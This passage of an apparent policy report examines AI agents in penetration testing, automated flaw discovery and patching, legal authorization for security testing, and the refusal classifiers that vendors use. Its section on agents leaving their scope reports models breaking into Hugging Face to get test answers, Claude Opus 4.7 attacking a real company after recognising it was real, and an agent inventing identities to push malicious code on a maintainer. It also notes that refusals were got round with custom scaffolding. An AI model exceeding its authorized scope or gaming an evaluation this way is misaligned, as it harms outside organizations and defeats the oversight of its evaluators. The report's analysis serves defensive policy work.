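Some of the false alarms came from ARTEMIS's poor handling of graphical interfaces. It reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. The same weakness made it miss a serious flaw that eight of the professionals found. It reported minor problems on that system and moved on. In another case, its tendency to use text commands helped it get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers could not load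 its web page.

ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents. But it tended to report a flaw immediately, whereas the best professionals were more likely to use the flaw to get further into the network. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent can find and prove individual flaws than that it can run a complete operation.

Lin and colleagues emphasize that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the version at that price placed in the middle of the rankings. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the wages of the people who watched the agents.

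Two of the existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task outright. ARTEMIS got no refusals from the same underlying models, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its scaffold and prompts. Such refusals could easily stop an honest tester who buys an ordinary coding tool but do little to stop an attacker who builds a custom agent.

The network was live, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. But the models are now more than a year old, and the Zero Energy results suggest that newer ones would do better.

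### Commercial agents

XBOW, a company that sells autonomous testing, announced in June 2025 that its agent had reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. XBOW's staff checked the agent's reports before submitting them. The ranking provides some evidence independent of XBOW's own claims, because the organizations that receive bug reports decide which ones to accept. But it also rewards volume, and much bug bounty work concerns individual flaws in websites, so a high rank doesn't show that an agent can move from one machine to another inside a defended company's network.

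Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS's code partly because they consider closed commercial tools like XBOW useful but inaccessible to many defenders. The better version of ARTEMIS also borrows from XBOW, switching between supervisor models much like a technique that XBOW's Albert Ziegler had described. But they didn't include XBOW in the comparison, so a buyer can't tell from their study whether it would have beaten the professionals or ARTEMIS.

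### Three agents and the thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds apply to models rather than products, so an agent's work on one job can only be evidence about the model it uses. The strength of that evidence depends a good deal on where the agent stops.

A scanner that uses a model to examine the insurer's machines and stops as soon as it suspects a flaw meets neither the High nor the Critical threshold. The High clause on vulnerabilities requires both discovery and exploitation, and the scanner never exploits anything. Even a suspected zero-day would not meet the matching Critical clause, which requires a working exploit. The answer changes if the scanner could go further and stops only because its maker designed it to, since OpenAI rates a model by the most it can do. A scanner limited in this way but built on GPT-6 Astra still uses a Critical model.

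An agent that finds a flaw and proves it by exploiting it does what the High clause on vulnerabilities describes, provided it did both parts itself and the flaw would be useful in a real intrusion. A single success is weak evidence of High capability, since a model would have to do this reliably on many systems to remove a bottleneck for attackers.

Read literally, the clause covers a lot, because it doesn't require a hardened target and default passwords are useful to intruders. ARTEMIS found and used some default passwords with GPT-5. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, months before it first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity, so it evidently expects more than that. If the tester points out the suspected flaw and the agent only proves it, the case for High is weaker because the agent didn't discover the flaw. If the agent finds and exploits a zero-day in well-protected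 critical software, and the model could repeat this across many such systems without help, the evidence points to Critical.

An agent told only to reach the client's domain controller, the server that manages logins, comes closest to the clauses that cover complete operations. If it gets there on its own, from outside, against reasonable defenses, it has done what the end-to-end clause of OpenAI's High threshold describes. The Critical clause also requires the model to devise a novel strategy, but it doesn't specify how new the strategy has to be. This makes the requirement hard to apply, because almost every intrusion combines familiar techniques in some new order.

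Zero Energy was nearly an example of the Critical clause. According to Thesis9, AISI considers the result a demonstration of the clause because the models devised a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The models' original research supports that judgment, but the router mistake weakens the claim that the attack was end-to-end.

On a weakly defended network like The Last Ones, the same instruction would not properly test either end-to-end clause, because both require a hardened target. Human involvement matters only if the human does some of the thinking. A tester who approves each step the agent proposes may make the test safer, but the model still does the planning. If the tester picks the route and the agent only runs her commands, the test provides much less evidence of what the model could do alone. The client's permission does not change any of these conclusions.

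### The demand for end-to-end testing

Buyers want complete operations partly because an attacker can combine small weaknesses into a serious breach. Suppose the insurer has a forgotten test server with a default password. The server stores an employee's login details, and the employee has used the same password for an administrator's account. A scanner might report the server as a minor problem and miss the stored login details and the reused password. An agent that uses all three weaknesses to reach the customer records shows the insurer why it urgently needs to fix the server.

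Networks also change constantly, so an annual test misses a server that someone sets up the following week. Lin and colleagues argue that human testers are too expensive to use continuously. At $60 an hour, two full weeks of a tester's work cost $4,800, against $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy. The comparison favors the agent, since Zero Energy is small and the $168 covers computing but not supervision. Still, the gap is large enough that an insurer could pay for substantial supervision and test every month.

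However, much of the benefit doesn't require full autonomy. Most of the valid findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were problems like default passwords, outdated software and files that anyone could open. The university could fix each of these without seeing an agent move from one to the next. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A person who reviews the findings can also catch false alarms, like the failed logins that ARTEMIS mistook for successful ones.

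The insurer's tester could work the same way, letting an agent scan the network overnight, then reading its suggestions in the morning and approving the exploits one at a time. This would be slower than a fully autonomous test, and she would lose some of the advantage of running many sub-agents at once. But she would find most of the easy flaws, and a typical company has many of them.

A company that has already fixed its easy flaws gets less from this approach. Experts designed and reviewed Zero Energy, and it still had a router mistake that exposed its internal systems. A bank with a similar network would want to know about such a mistake and what an attacker could reach through it. Finding out whether its security team would notice an AI intruder working at full speed requires running one. Demand for full autonomy is therefore probably strongest among well-defended organizations, which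 are also the targets that OpenAI's thresholds focus on most.

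## Automated discovery and patching of flaws

The insurer can change a default password or correct a router setting by itself, but if the flaw is in someone else's software, it usually has to wait for the maintainers to patch it. Their patch protects every company that installs it. AI agents can now do much of the work of producing patches.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Suppose the insurer's customers upload photos of damaged cars, and its website opens them with a free image library. The library reads the picture's size from the start of the file and sets aside that much memory, but doesn't check that the rest of the file fits. If the file understates the picture's size, the library writes past the end of that memory.

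An agent can find this *candidate* flaw by reading the code and noticing the missing check, or by running a fuzzer, a program that feeds the library huge numbers of altered files to see which ones crash it. Models can flag possible flaws much faster than people can check them, so the agent must then *confirm* the flaw with a file that triggers it.

Then it *judges severity*. The flaw is serious for the insurer because any stranger can upload a photo. It would matter much less in a program that only opens files the company made itself.

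The patch may be a line or two of code that rejects files whose contents don't fit. To test it, the agent opens the triggering file again to see whether the library still crashes, then runs the project's other tests to check that ordinary photos still open. The maintainers can keep the triggering file as a regression test, which will fail if a later change brings the flaw back.

An outsider who finds a flaw normally *discloses* it to the maintainers in private. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's custom of publishing details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever comes first. Finally, the insurer has to *install* the patch.

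| Step | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|
| Find a candidate flaw | High, since an attacker needs one too |
| Confirm it with a triggering input | High, as a starting point for an exploit |
| Judge severity | High, since it shows which flaws are worth exploiting |
| Write a patch | Low until the maintainers publish it |
| Test the patch | Low, unless the test includes trying to get around the patch |
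| Disclose the flaw | High once the details are public, until users install the patch |
| Install the patch | None |

### Crashes and exploits

A photo that crashes the image library on an insurer's website proves that the library writes to memory it shouldn't, but the crash alone doesn't let anyone into the site. To turn it into an exploit, an attacker has to control what the library writes and where, and usually has to get past other protections.

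A flaw in Chrome's V8 engine shows how much more an exploit can require than a patch. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, found that V8 sometimes skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers. The conversion could then produce an unexpectedly large number, and a web page that used this number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. V8 would still confine the attacker to a walled-off region of memory, and escaping it generally took a second flaw, which the model also found. To repair the first flaw, a maintainer needs to know about the skipped check but not about the second flaw.

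Benchmarks also measure the two skills separately. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on reproducing known flaws and 39.5% on turning known flaws into exploits that run an attacker's code. The tests use different flaws, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The gap has probably narrowed since, given GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. With the strongest models, whether a patching tool also builds exploits increasingly depends on what its maker allows.

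One good reason to let AI write working exploits is that maintainers get many reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless, and an exploit shows that a flaw can be used in an attack. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, recently received 45 reports from Anthropic. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) relays an analysis of 34 of them, in which 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor and nine still awaited a decision. If Anthropic had required an exploit for each report, few of those 19 would have reached the maintainers.

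Exploits also help maintainers decide what to fix first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. When nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings give an overworked maintainer little help in setting priorities.

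A maintainer who already has a crash and can see the faulty line rarely needs an exploit to write the fix. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that its researchers confirmed 34 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system and built working demonstrations of privilege escalation for seven. Building an exploit takes time, and an attacker could steal and use it. An agent's failure to build one doesn't show that the flaw is harmless, because a better agent might soon succeed.

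Careful checking can also cut false reports without a full exploit. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) describes his own small AI scanning project, which cross-checks each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. The project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. The figures are his own and the scale is small, but the fix rate is far higher than for Anthropic's scans.

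This argument works best for memory errors like the one in the image library. Other flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic (2026) lists one in Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, that let an outsider bypass the login and get administrator rights. The obvious way to confirm such a flaw is to get in without a password, as an attacker would, and the regression test has to try the same thing. A safeguard that permitted crashes and blocked exploits would therefore allow most work on memory errors but obstruct the repair of broken logins.

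### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest experiment in patching without exploits was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair flaws with no human help. It ended in August 2025 and used AI models that are now old. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked on real open-source programs for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the programs, most of them modeled on old ones.

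To prove a flaw, a system only had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six. In the semifinal, a system got credit for a patch only if it also supplied its own proof. The organizers dropped that rule because it penalized systems that were good at patching flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, they tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, so a system could earn points for patching a flaw it had never triggered.

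*Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* use a total of 70, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%. The slides also give an average of 45 minutes per patch and a cost of about $152 per successful task.

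The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11, three of them without an input that triggered the flaw. All 11 were in Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C programs.

These totals combine seven systems, so a company using only one of them should expect less. A patch can also stop the crash and pass every test without repairing the underlying mistake. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, notes that the organizers checked the submitted patches by hand for this reason. The contest is still good evidence that automated patching can work without a full exploit, but it provides less evidence about whether busy maintainers would accept the patches.

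### Patching tools under OpenAI's High threshold

One of OpenAI's two routes to a High rating is automating the "discovery and exploitation" of flaws that matter in real operations. Whether a patching tool does this depends on what counts as exploitation, and researchers use the word loosely. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated flaw-finding, describes DARPA's contest as requiring "detection, exploitation, and patching", although causing a crash was enough to meet the exploitation requirement. Under that definition, an agent that crashes an image library and then patches the flaw meets OpenAI's criterion.

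By "High", OpenAI evidently means something more demanding than crashing a library on a test machine, since it has associated High models with zero-day exploits and complex intrusions. A tool that only finds, triggers and fixes flaws is therefore weak evidence of a High model, however many flaws it fixes.

A tool that finds flaws and builds an exploit for each one, to show the maintainers which ones matter, does both things the clause names, as does a testing agent that proves its findings. The clause makes no exception for tools whose findings are then patched. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that can lead to privilege escalation, and is working with partners to get them repaired. OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical.

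OpenAI's access rules from August 2026 made a similar distinction. Approved defenders could get one level of access to find flaws and check patches, but needed another to check exploits.

### Google's and OpenAI's patching agents

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. The maintainers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. By then, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and people had reviewed each one before submission.

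CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone finds a particular flaw in it, and this work is of almost no use to an attacker. Google used CodeMender to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library much like the one in the insurer's website. The annotations make the compiler insert the kind of size check that the insurer's library lacked.

OpenAI's Codex Security covers more of the pipeline. It analyzes a company's code for plausible flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach them, and writes and tests patches. People decide which changes to apply. OpenAI reports that the tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software classified at least 500,000 more as fixed. These figures show that the tool is widely used, but not how many of the findings an attacker could have exploited. Constantin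 (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, reported in July that OpenAI had released the command-line tool's code but still restricted access to the scanner.

For open-source projects, OpenAI also funds human reviewers. In its Patch the Planet program, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess severity before a maintainer sees it. Early work on 19 projects identified hundreds of problems and led to dozens of accepted patches. OpenAI says the review is necessary because its models still produce many false alarms.

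### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had withheld the model from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. About 50 organizations got access at first. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Paganini, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase among them. By June, Anthropic was expanding the group (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October, it merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals, creating three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

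In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies can fix flaws in their own code without having to persuade anyone else to act.

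The work has gone more slowly for open-source software. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself, and human reviewers check the results before they go to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of these results and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Neither includes flaws that partners fix privately in their own products.

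| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | No count available |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck used the ledger in a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It emphasized that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reported VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine by publication.

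Anthropic's dashboard is a better measure of patching. It shows 208 more patches over the same two months because it counts every fix that maintainers release, even if they never answered the report. Cornelißen found that the 217 are part of the 629. Anthropic withholds details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference. VulnCheck also compares fixes with all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. They had patched 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported.

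That rate is still low, though higher than in May. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from May 22, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. Most maintainers had not yet had their 90 days, which could fairly explain the low rate then. By November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these are probably not real flaws, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check.

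Anthropic's accuracy figure of 94.2% applies to the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, not to those reports. These findings were about a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic prioritized serious ones when choosing what to send out. The figure also counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

VulnCheck's criticism of duplicates is partly mistaken. It took their rise from two to more than 1,600 in two months as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a bug that Anthropic had already found itself. Many duplicates had already gone to maintainers, so they still wasted maintainers' time. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that delayed reporting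 has drawbacks.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low count could equally mean that defenders fixed the important flaws in time. It is also weak evidence of what criminals would do with unrestricted access to Mythos.

Both sides agree that people are now the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports to maintainers who ask for them. Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026) explains that the reports include proposed fixes. This could save maintainers work, but it also leaves them to filter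 out the false reports. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it was getting so many.

### What a published patch gives away

Reporting a flaw publicly shows it to attackers before a patch exists. Reporting it privately only delays the exposure, because the patch also reveals the flaw.

Suppose the maintainers of an image library add a line that rejects any photo too large for the memory set aside for it. Anyone can find that line by comparing the old and new versions, and an attacker can learn from it which part of the program to attack and what kind of file to build. Instead of searching the whole library, the attacker only has to make a file that the new line would reject, then turn the crash it causes in the old version into an exploit. If the maintainers also publish the regression test, the attacker can get the crashing file from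 it.

A patch can also help people find similar flaws in other programs. Trail of Bits built a system that takes old, published flaws, identifies the kind of mistake behind each one, and has AI agents search other software for the same mistake. The company's engineers found the models especially good at this. An attacker could use the same method with each new patch.

Defenders can prepare protections before they make a flaw public. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post from October 2026 describes two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. While PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, companies including Cloudflare and Wiz helped prepare protections for when the flaws became public. But Wiz had found both flaws independently, so keeping them secret could not have protected PHP's users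 for long.

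## Authorization: who may attack what

The researchers who found the two PHP flaws didn't need anyone's permission, because PHP's code is public and they could attack copies on their own machines. Trying the same exploits on someone else's website without permission would have been illegal in most countries. OpenAI's thresholds don't distinguish between these cases, but a safeguard must distinguish between them to block criminals without blocking testers.

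### What an authorization covers

Authorization must come from someone entitled to give it, and it covers only the systems, methods and dates it names. A tester who exceeds any of these limits is in much the same legal position as an intruder for that part of her work.

| Part of the authorization | In the insurer's test | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A manager responsible for the network | An employee who only has a login |
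| Systems | The addresses on the client's list | A contractor's server that the network connects to |
| Methods | Exploits, password cracking, calls to the help desk | Flooding a server with traffic until it fails |
| Dates | The two weeks in the contract | The same scan a day later |

Someone other than a system's owner can sometimes give permission to test it. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) is a recent edition of the 2001 Budapest treaty, with its official commentary. According to the commentary, access is lawful if the "owner or other right holder" of all or part of a system has authorized it. An insurer that rents servers can therefore permit tests of whatever it controls on them. A court or statute can also authorize access, and nobody needs special permission to open a public web page.

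Under the same commentary, an authorized security test isn't a crime even if it seriously disrupts the system. The client therefore has good reason to specify the permitted methods as carefully as the targets.

Several documents can record the authorization. The contract usually covers payment, confidentiality and liability, and the rules of engagement set the technical limits. NIST's 2008 manual includes a template for these rules, with space for the addresses the tester may and may not attack, the schedule, the people to call if something breaks, and signatures. Testers often also carry a short letter with a manager's phone number, in case a guard or police officer stops them.

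A company that runs a bug bounty publishes its terms. These terms typically list the websites that hackers may test, forbid methods such as flooding a site with traffic, and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. They often have no end date or signature, but an AI developer can read them for itself, which it can't do with a private contract.

### Intent, credentials and defensive purpose

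In 2005 a British court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, of unauthorized access to a charity's website. He had donated to its tsunami appeal, begun to suspect the site was fake, and typed an altered address to check. His good intentions did not make the access authorized. Guinchard cites the case in *Towards a supportive legal environment for global cybersecurity*, among several convictions of independent researchers in Europe and the United States.

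A professional certificate doesn't give permission either. Suppose the insurer's certified tester finds a saved password for the network of a company that repairs customers' cars. If she logs in with it, she breaks into a business that never agreed to a test. The insurer would probably like to know whether an attacker could reach its own systems through the repair company, but it can't consent on that company's behalf.

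Even a client with a purely defensive purpose can authorize more than it has the right to. If an insurer's website runs on a cloud company's servers, the insurer can permit attacks on its own website but not on the equipment that other customers share. A similar mistake led to arrests in Iowa in 2019. The state's court administration had hired the security company Coalfire to test courthouses, partly through physical break-ins, and two Coalfire employees entered one at night with a letter of authorization. The county owned the building, and its sheriff maintained that the state had no right to authorize a break-in. The two men went to jail, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges.

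### Laws on tools that serve both sides

Lawmakers faced the dual-use problem long before AI models could write exploits. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires countries to outlaw making, selling or obtaining hacking tools for use in computer crimes. Its drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove this. They also rejected a rule that would have covered every tool and made guilt depend on intent alone.

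The compromise covers tools "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, which the drafters expected to exclude most dual-use tools. The accused must also have intended to use the tool for such a crime. A separate paragraph makes clear that the article doesn't apply to tools for "authorised testing or protection".

These protections work well for an invited tester but don't help someone who tests a live system uninvited, because the treaty's basic offense is access "without right". The drafters knew that hacking had sometimes exposed weaknesses, and let each country narrow the offense, for example to cases of dishonest intent.

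Guinchard considers this inadequate and argues that courts should judge security research by whether it was necessary and proportionate, rather than whether it was permitted, and that researchers should be able to raise a public-interest defense. Guinchard also cites estimates that rewarding outside researchers is two to 100 times more cost-effective than employing a permanent security team. The range is too wide to show how much any one company would save, but it supports the view that scaring these researchers away is expensive.

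#### Germany's section 202c

Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in August 2007 as section 202c, but left out two of the article's protections, the word "primarily" and the paragraph on authorized testing. The section made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to prepare a computer crime by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose was to commit one. The government made the section's scope less clear by explaining that a program could be covered even if crime was only one of its purposes. Stuckenberg, an expert who advised the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had warned that a program's suitability for crime must not be enough to bring it under the law, because criminals can misuse harmless everyday programs.

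Three people filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. One ran a security company whose penetration testers used dual-use tools and malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a professor in Berlin, gave his students tools such as the network scanner nmap and knew that a few students had misused them. The third was a Linux user with nmap on his computer. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the section made security work harder while criminals could still get their tools online and from abroad.

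In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the BVerfG declined to hear the complaints, but its reasoning gave the three complainants most of what they wanted. It held that section 202c covers a program only if its developer meant it for crime and showed that intention outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising, which excluded nmap. The malware from the forums could well be covered, but the testers who obtained it had their clients' consent and so were not preparing a crime.

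The court thus fixed the section by interpreting it, but the text stayed the same. In 2013, a draft for a Bundestag commission still described uncertainty in security companies and universities, and recommended clarifying the law if necessary. Companies could reduce their legal risk by keeping good records, and Jlussi's industry guide to section 202c covered care, documentation and consent in handling hacking tools.

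#### The US policy on good-faith research

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access without authorization and has no general exception for security research. A researcher who entered a system only to report a flaw could therefore face the same charge as a thief. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research. The policy applies only if the researcher's sole purpose is to test, investigate or fix a flaw, the work is designed to avoid harm, and the results are used mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. It doesn't cover someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner.

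Unlike the German court, the department protected some people who have no permission. But the policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors don't have to follow it and the system's owner can still sue.

#### Export controls on intrusion software

About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", largely to keep companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. Many exploits fit the definition, so a researcher who explained one to a maintainer abroad might have needed an export license.

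The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, and security companies objected so strongly that the government went back to renegotiate them. The same year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the export rules were difficult to comply with.

In December 2017 the member countries exempted technical knowledge that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. The US rules that took effect in March 2022 also allow many exports of the remaining controlled items without a license. This permission doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

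### Judging authorization before the event

Criminal courts judge authorization after an attack, when they can read the contract, compare the list of authorized addresses with the server logs and question the manager who signed. An AI developer has to decide whether to help before the attack, usually with only the request and the account's history as evidence. Some of the people asking will be criminals posing as testers.

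The timing matters most for the rules that protect people who test without permission. Whether research was proportionate depends on facts such as how much data the researcher opened and whom she told about the flaw, and the Justice Department's test also depends on what she does with the results. A developer can't know any of this when the researcher asks for an exploit. Written authorization exists before the test begins, so a developer can at least ask for it. This is a good practical reason for developers to rely on permission, even if Guinchard is right that courts shouldn't.

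An AI developer that always demanded a contract would turn away many legitimate users. For example, someone who looks for flaws in a copy of an image library on her own computer has no client and doesn't need one. Since there may be no permission to check, the developer has to consider what she might do with the exploit.

The contrast between law and AI safeguards also has limits. Criminal law affects people before they act, as it did the professor who feared prosecution for teaching. Developers can close accounts after an attack, although this doesn't recover stolen records. Export licensing is the closest precedent for what developers do, because officials decide before the item leaves the country. That precedent isn't encouraging, since the member countries took four years to exempt sharing flaws with the people who fix them.

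The later US rule looks more useful as a template. Exporters don't have to prove that every customer has authorization, but they can't ignore signs that a customer lacks it. An AI developer could treat testers the same way. This would be weaker protection for an AI developer, which may have millions of users it has never dealt with, because a company selling specialized security tools tends to know its customers. Anthropic was stricter with its model Fable 5, choosing to block penetration testing and exploit development until it could better limit them to "known good actors".

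In the German case, the constitutional court refused to treat a program as criminal merely because it was suitable for crime, and OpenAI's capability thresholds measure something close to suitability. That doesn't make the thresholds a mistake, because people faced prison under Section 202c, whereas a threshold leads at worst to a refusal or a closed account. A Critical model might also take over a network that nmap can only map. But a tool's suitability for crime isn't evidence about the person using it, so it is a better reason to take precautions with a model than to turn away a particular tester.

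### Agents that leave their scope

Even if a developer could check every authorization perfectly before giving the insurer's tester access to the model, her agent might still find and use the repair company's password. In 2026, agents attacked outsiders during permitted evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, all of which would pass any check on who may use a model for security testing.

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI's right to test its own models did not give them permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

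The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation but set no limits on where they could search. In four of the runs, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company.

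The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized this in all four runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly dismissed it. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

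Agents exceeded the test's limits more often in AISI's evaluation. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two further cases on the same day as AISI.

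These figures don't show how often agents leave their scope in ordinary use, because the evaluators had turned off or reduced safeguards that ordinary users get. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But approved testers are the customers most likely to receive a model with fewer safeguards. Their work also resembles these evaluations, since a penetration test gives an agent a difficult target and rewards it for finding unexpected ways in.

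Some of the agents had been misled about their situation. If a prompt describes everything as a simulation, an agent has some reason to treat a real server as part of it, just as a human tester might attack the wrong company because of a typo in the client's list. That can't explain every case, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real, and some of AISI's agents went outside the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

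Courts may also find such cases difficult. The offenses in the Budapest Convention require intent, and its rule on companies that fail to supervise their staff applies to crimes committed by a "natural person". If the insurer's tester never meant her agent to enter the repair company's network, it is unclear who has committed a crime. That uncertainty makes it more important to keep the agent in scope during the test.

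In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for outside evaluators that amount to rules of engagement for an agent. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Evaluators should phrase these limits as instructions, for example by telling the agent not to use the internet rather than saying that it has no access. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way to complete the task. The same could happen in a client's penetration test if the target server were offline.

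Anthropic also asks evaluators to run a separate monitor, configured with the authorized scope, that alerts a person if the agent leaves that scope and ends the run. Clear instructions might have prevented some of the incidents, but they work only if the agent interprets and follows them correctly. A monitor can catch an agent that doesn't, provided it detects the violation in time. Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

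## Blocking by the content of a request

Most users never show an AI developer a contract. When the insurer's tester asks a model for an exploit, software allows or blocks the request almost at once, based only on its wording and the conversation around it. This is an easy way to limit misuse because it requires no application forms, reviewers or waiting, but the text may contain very little information about who she is.

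### How models and classifiers decide

Developers can train the model itself to refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer writes a detailed policy, then trains the model on examples based on it, some written by people and some generated by software.

A developer can also run a classifier on both the user's request and the main model's output. The classifier blocks the exchange if either one too closely resembles the misuse it was trained to recognize. The developer sets how close a match must be to trigger a block. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

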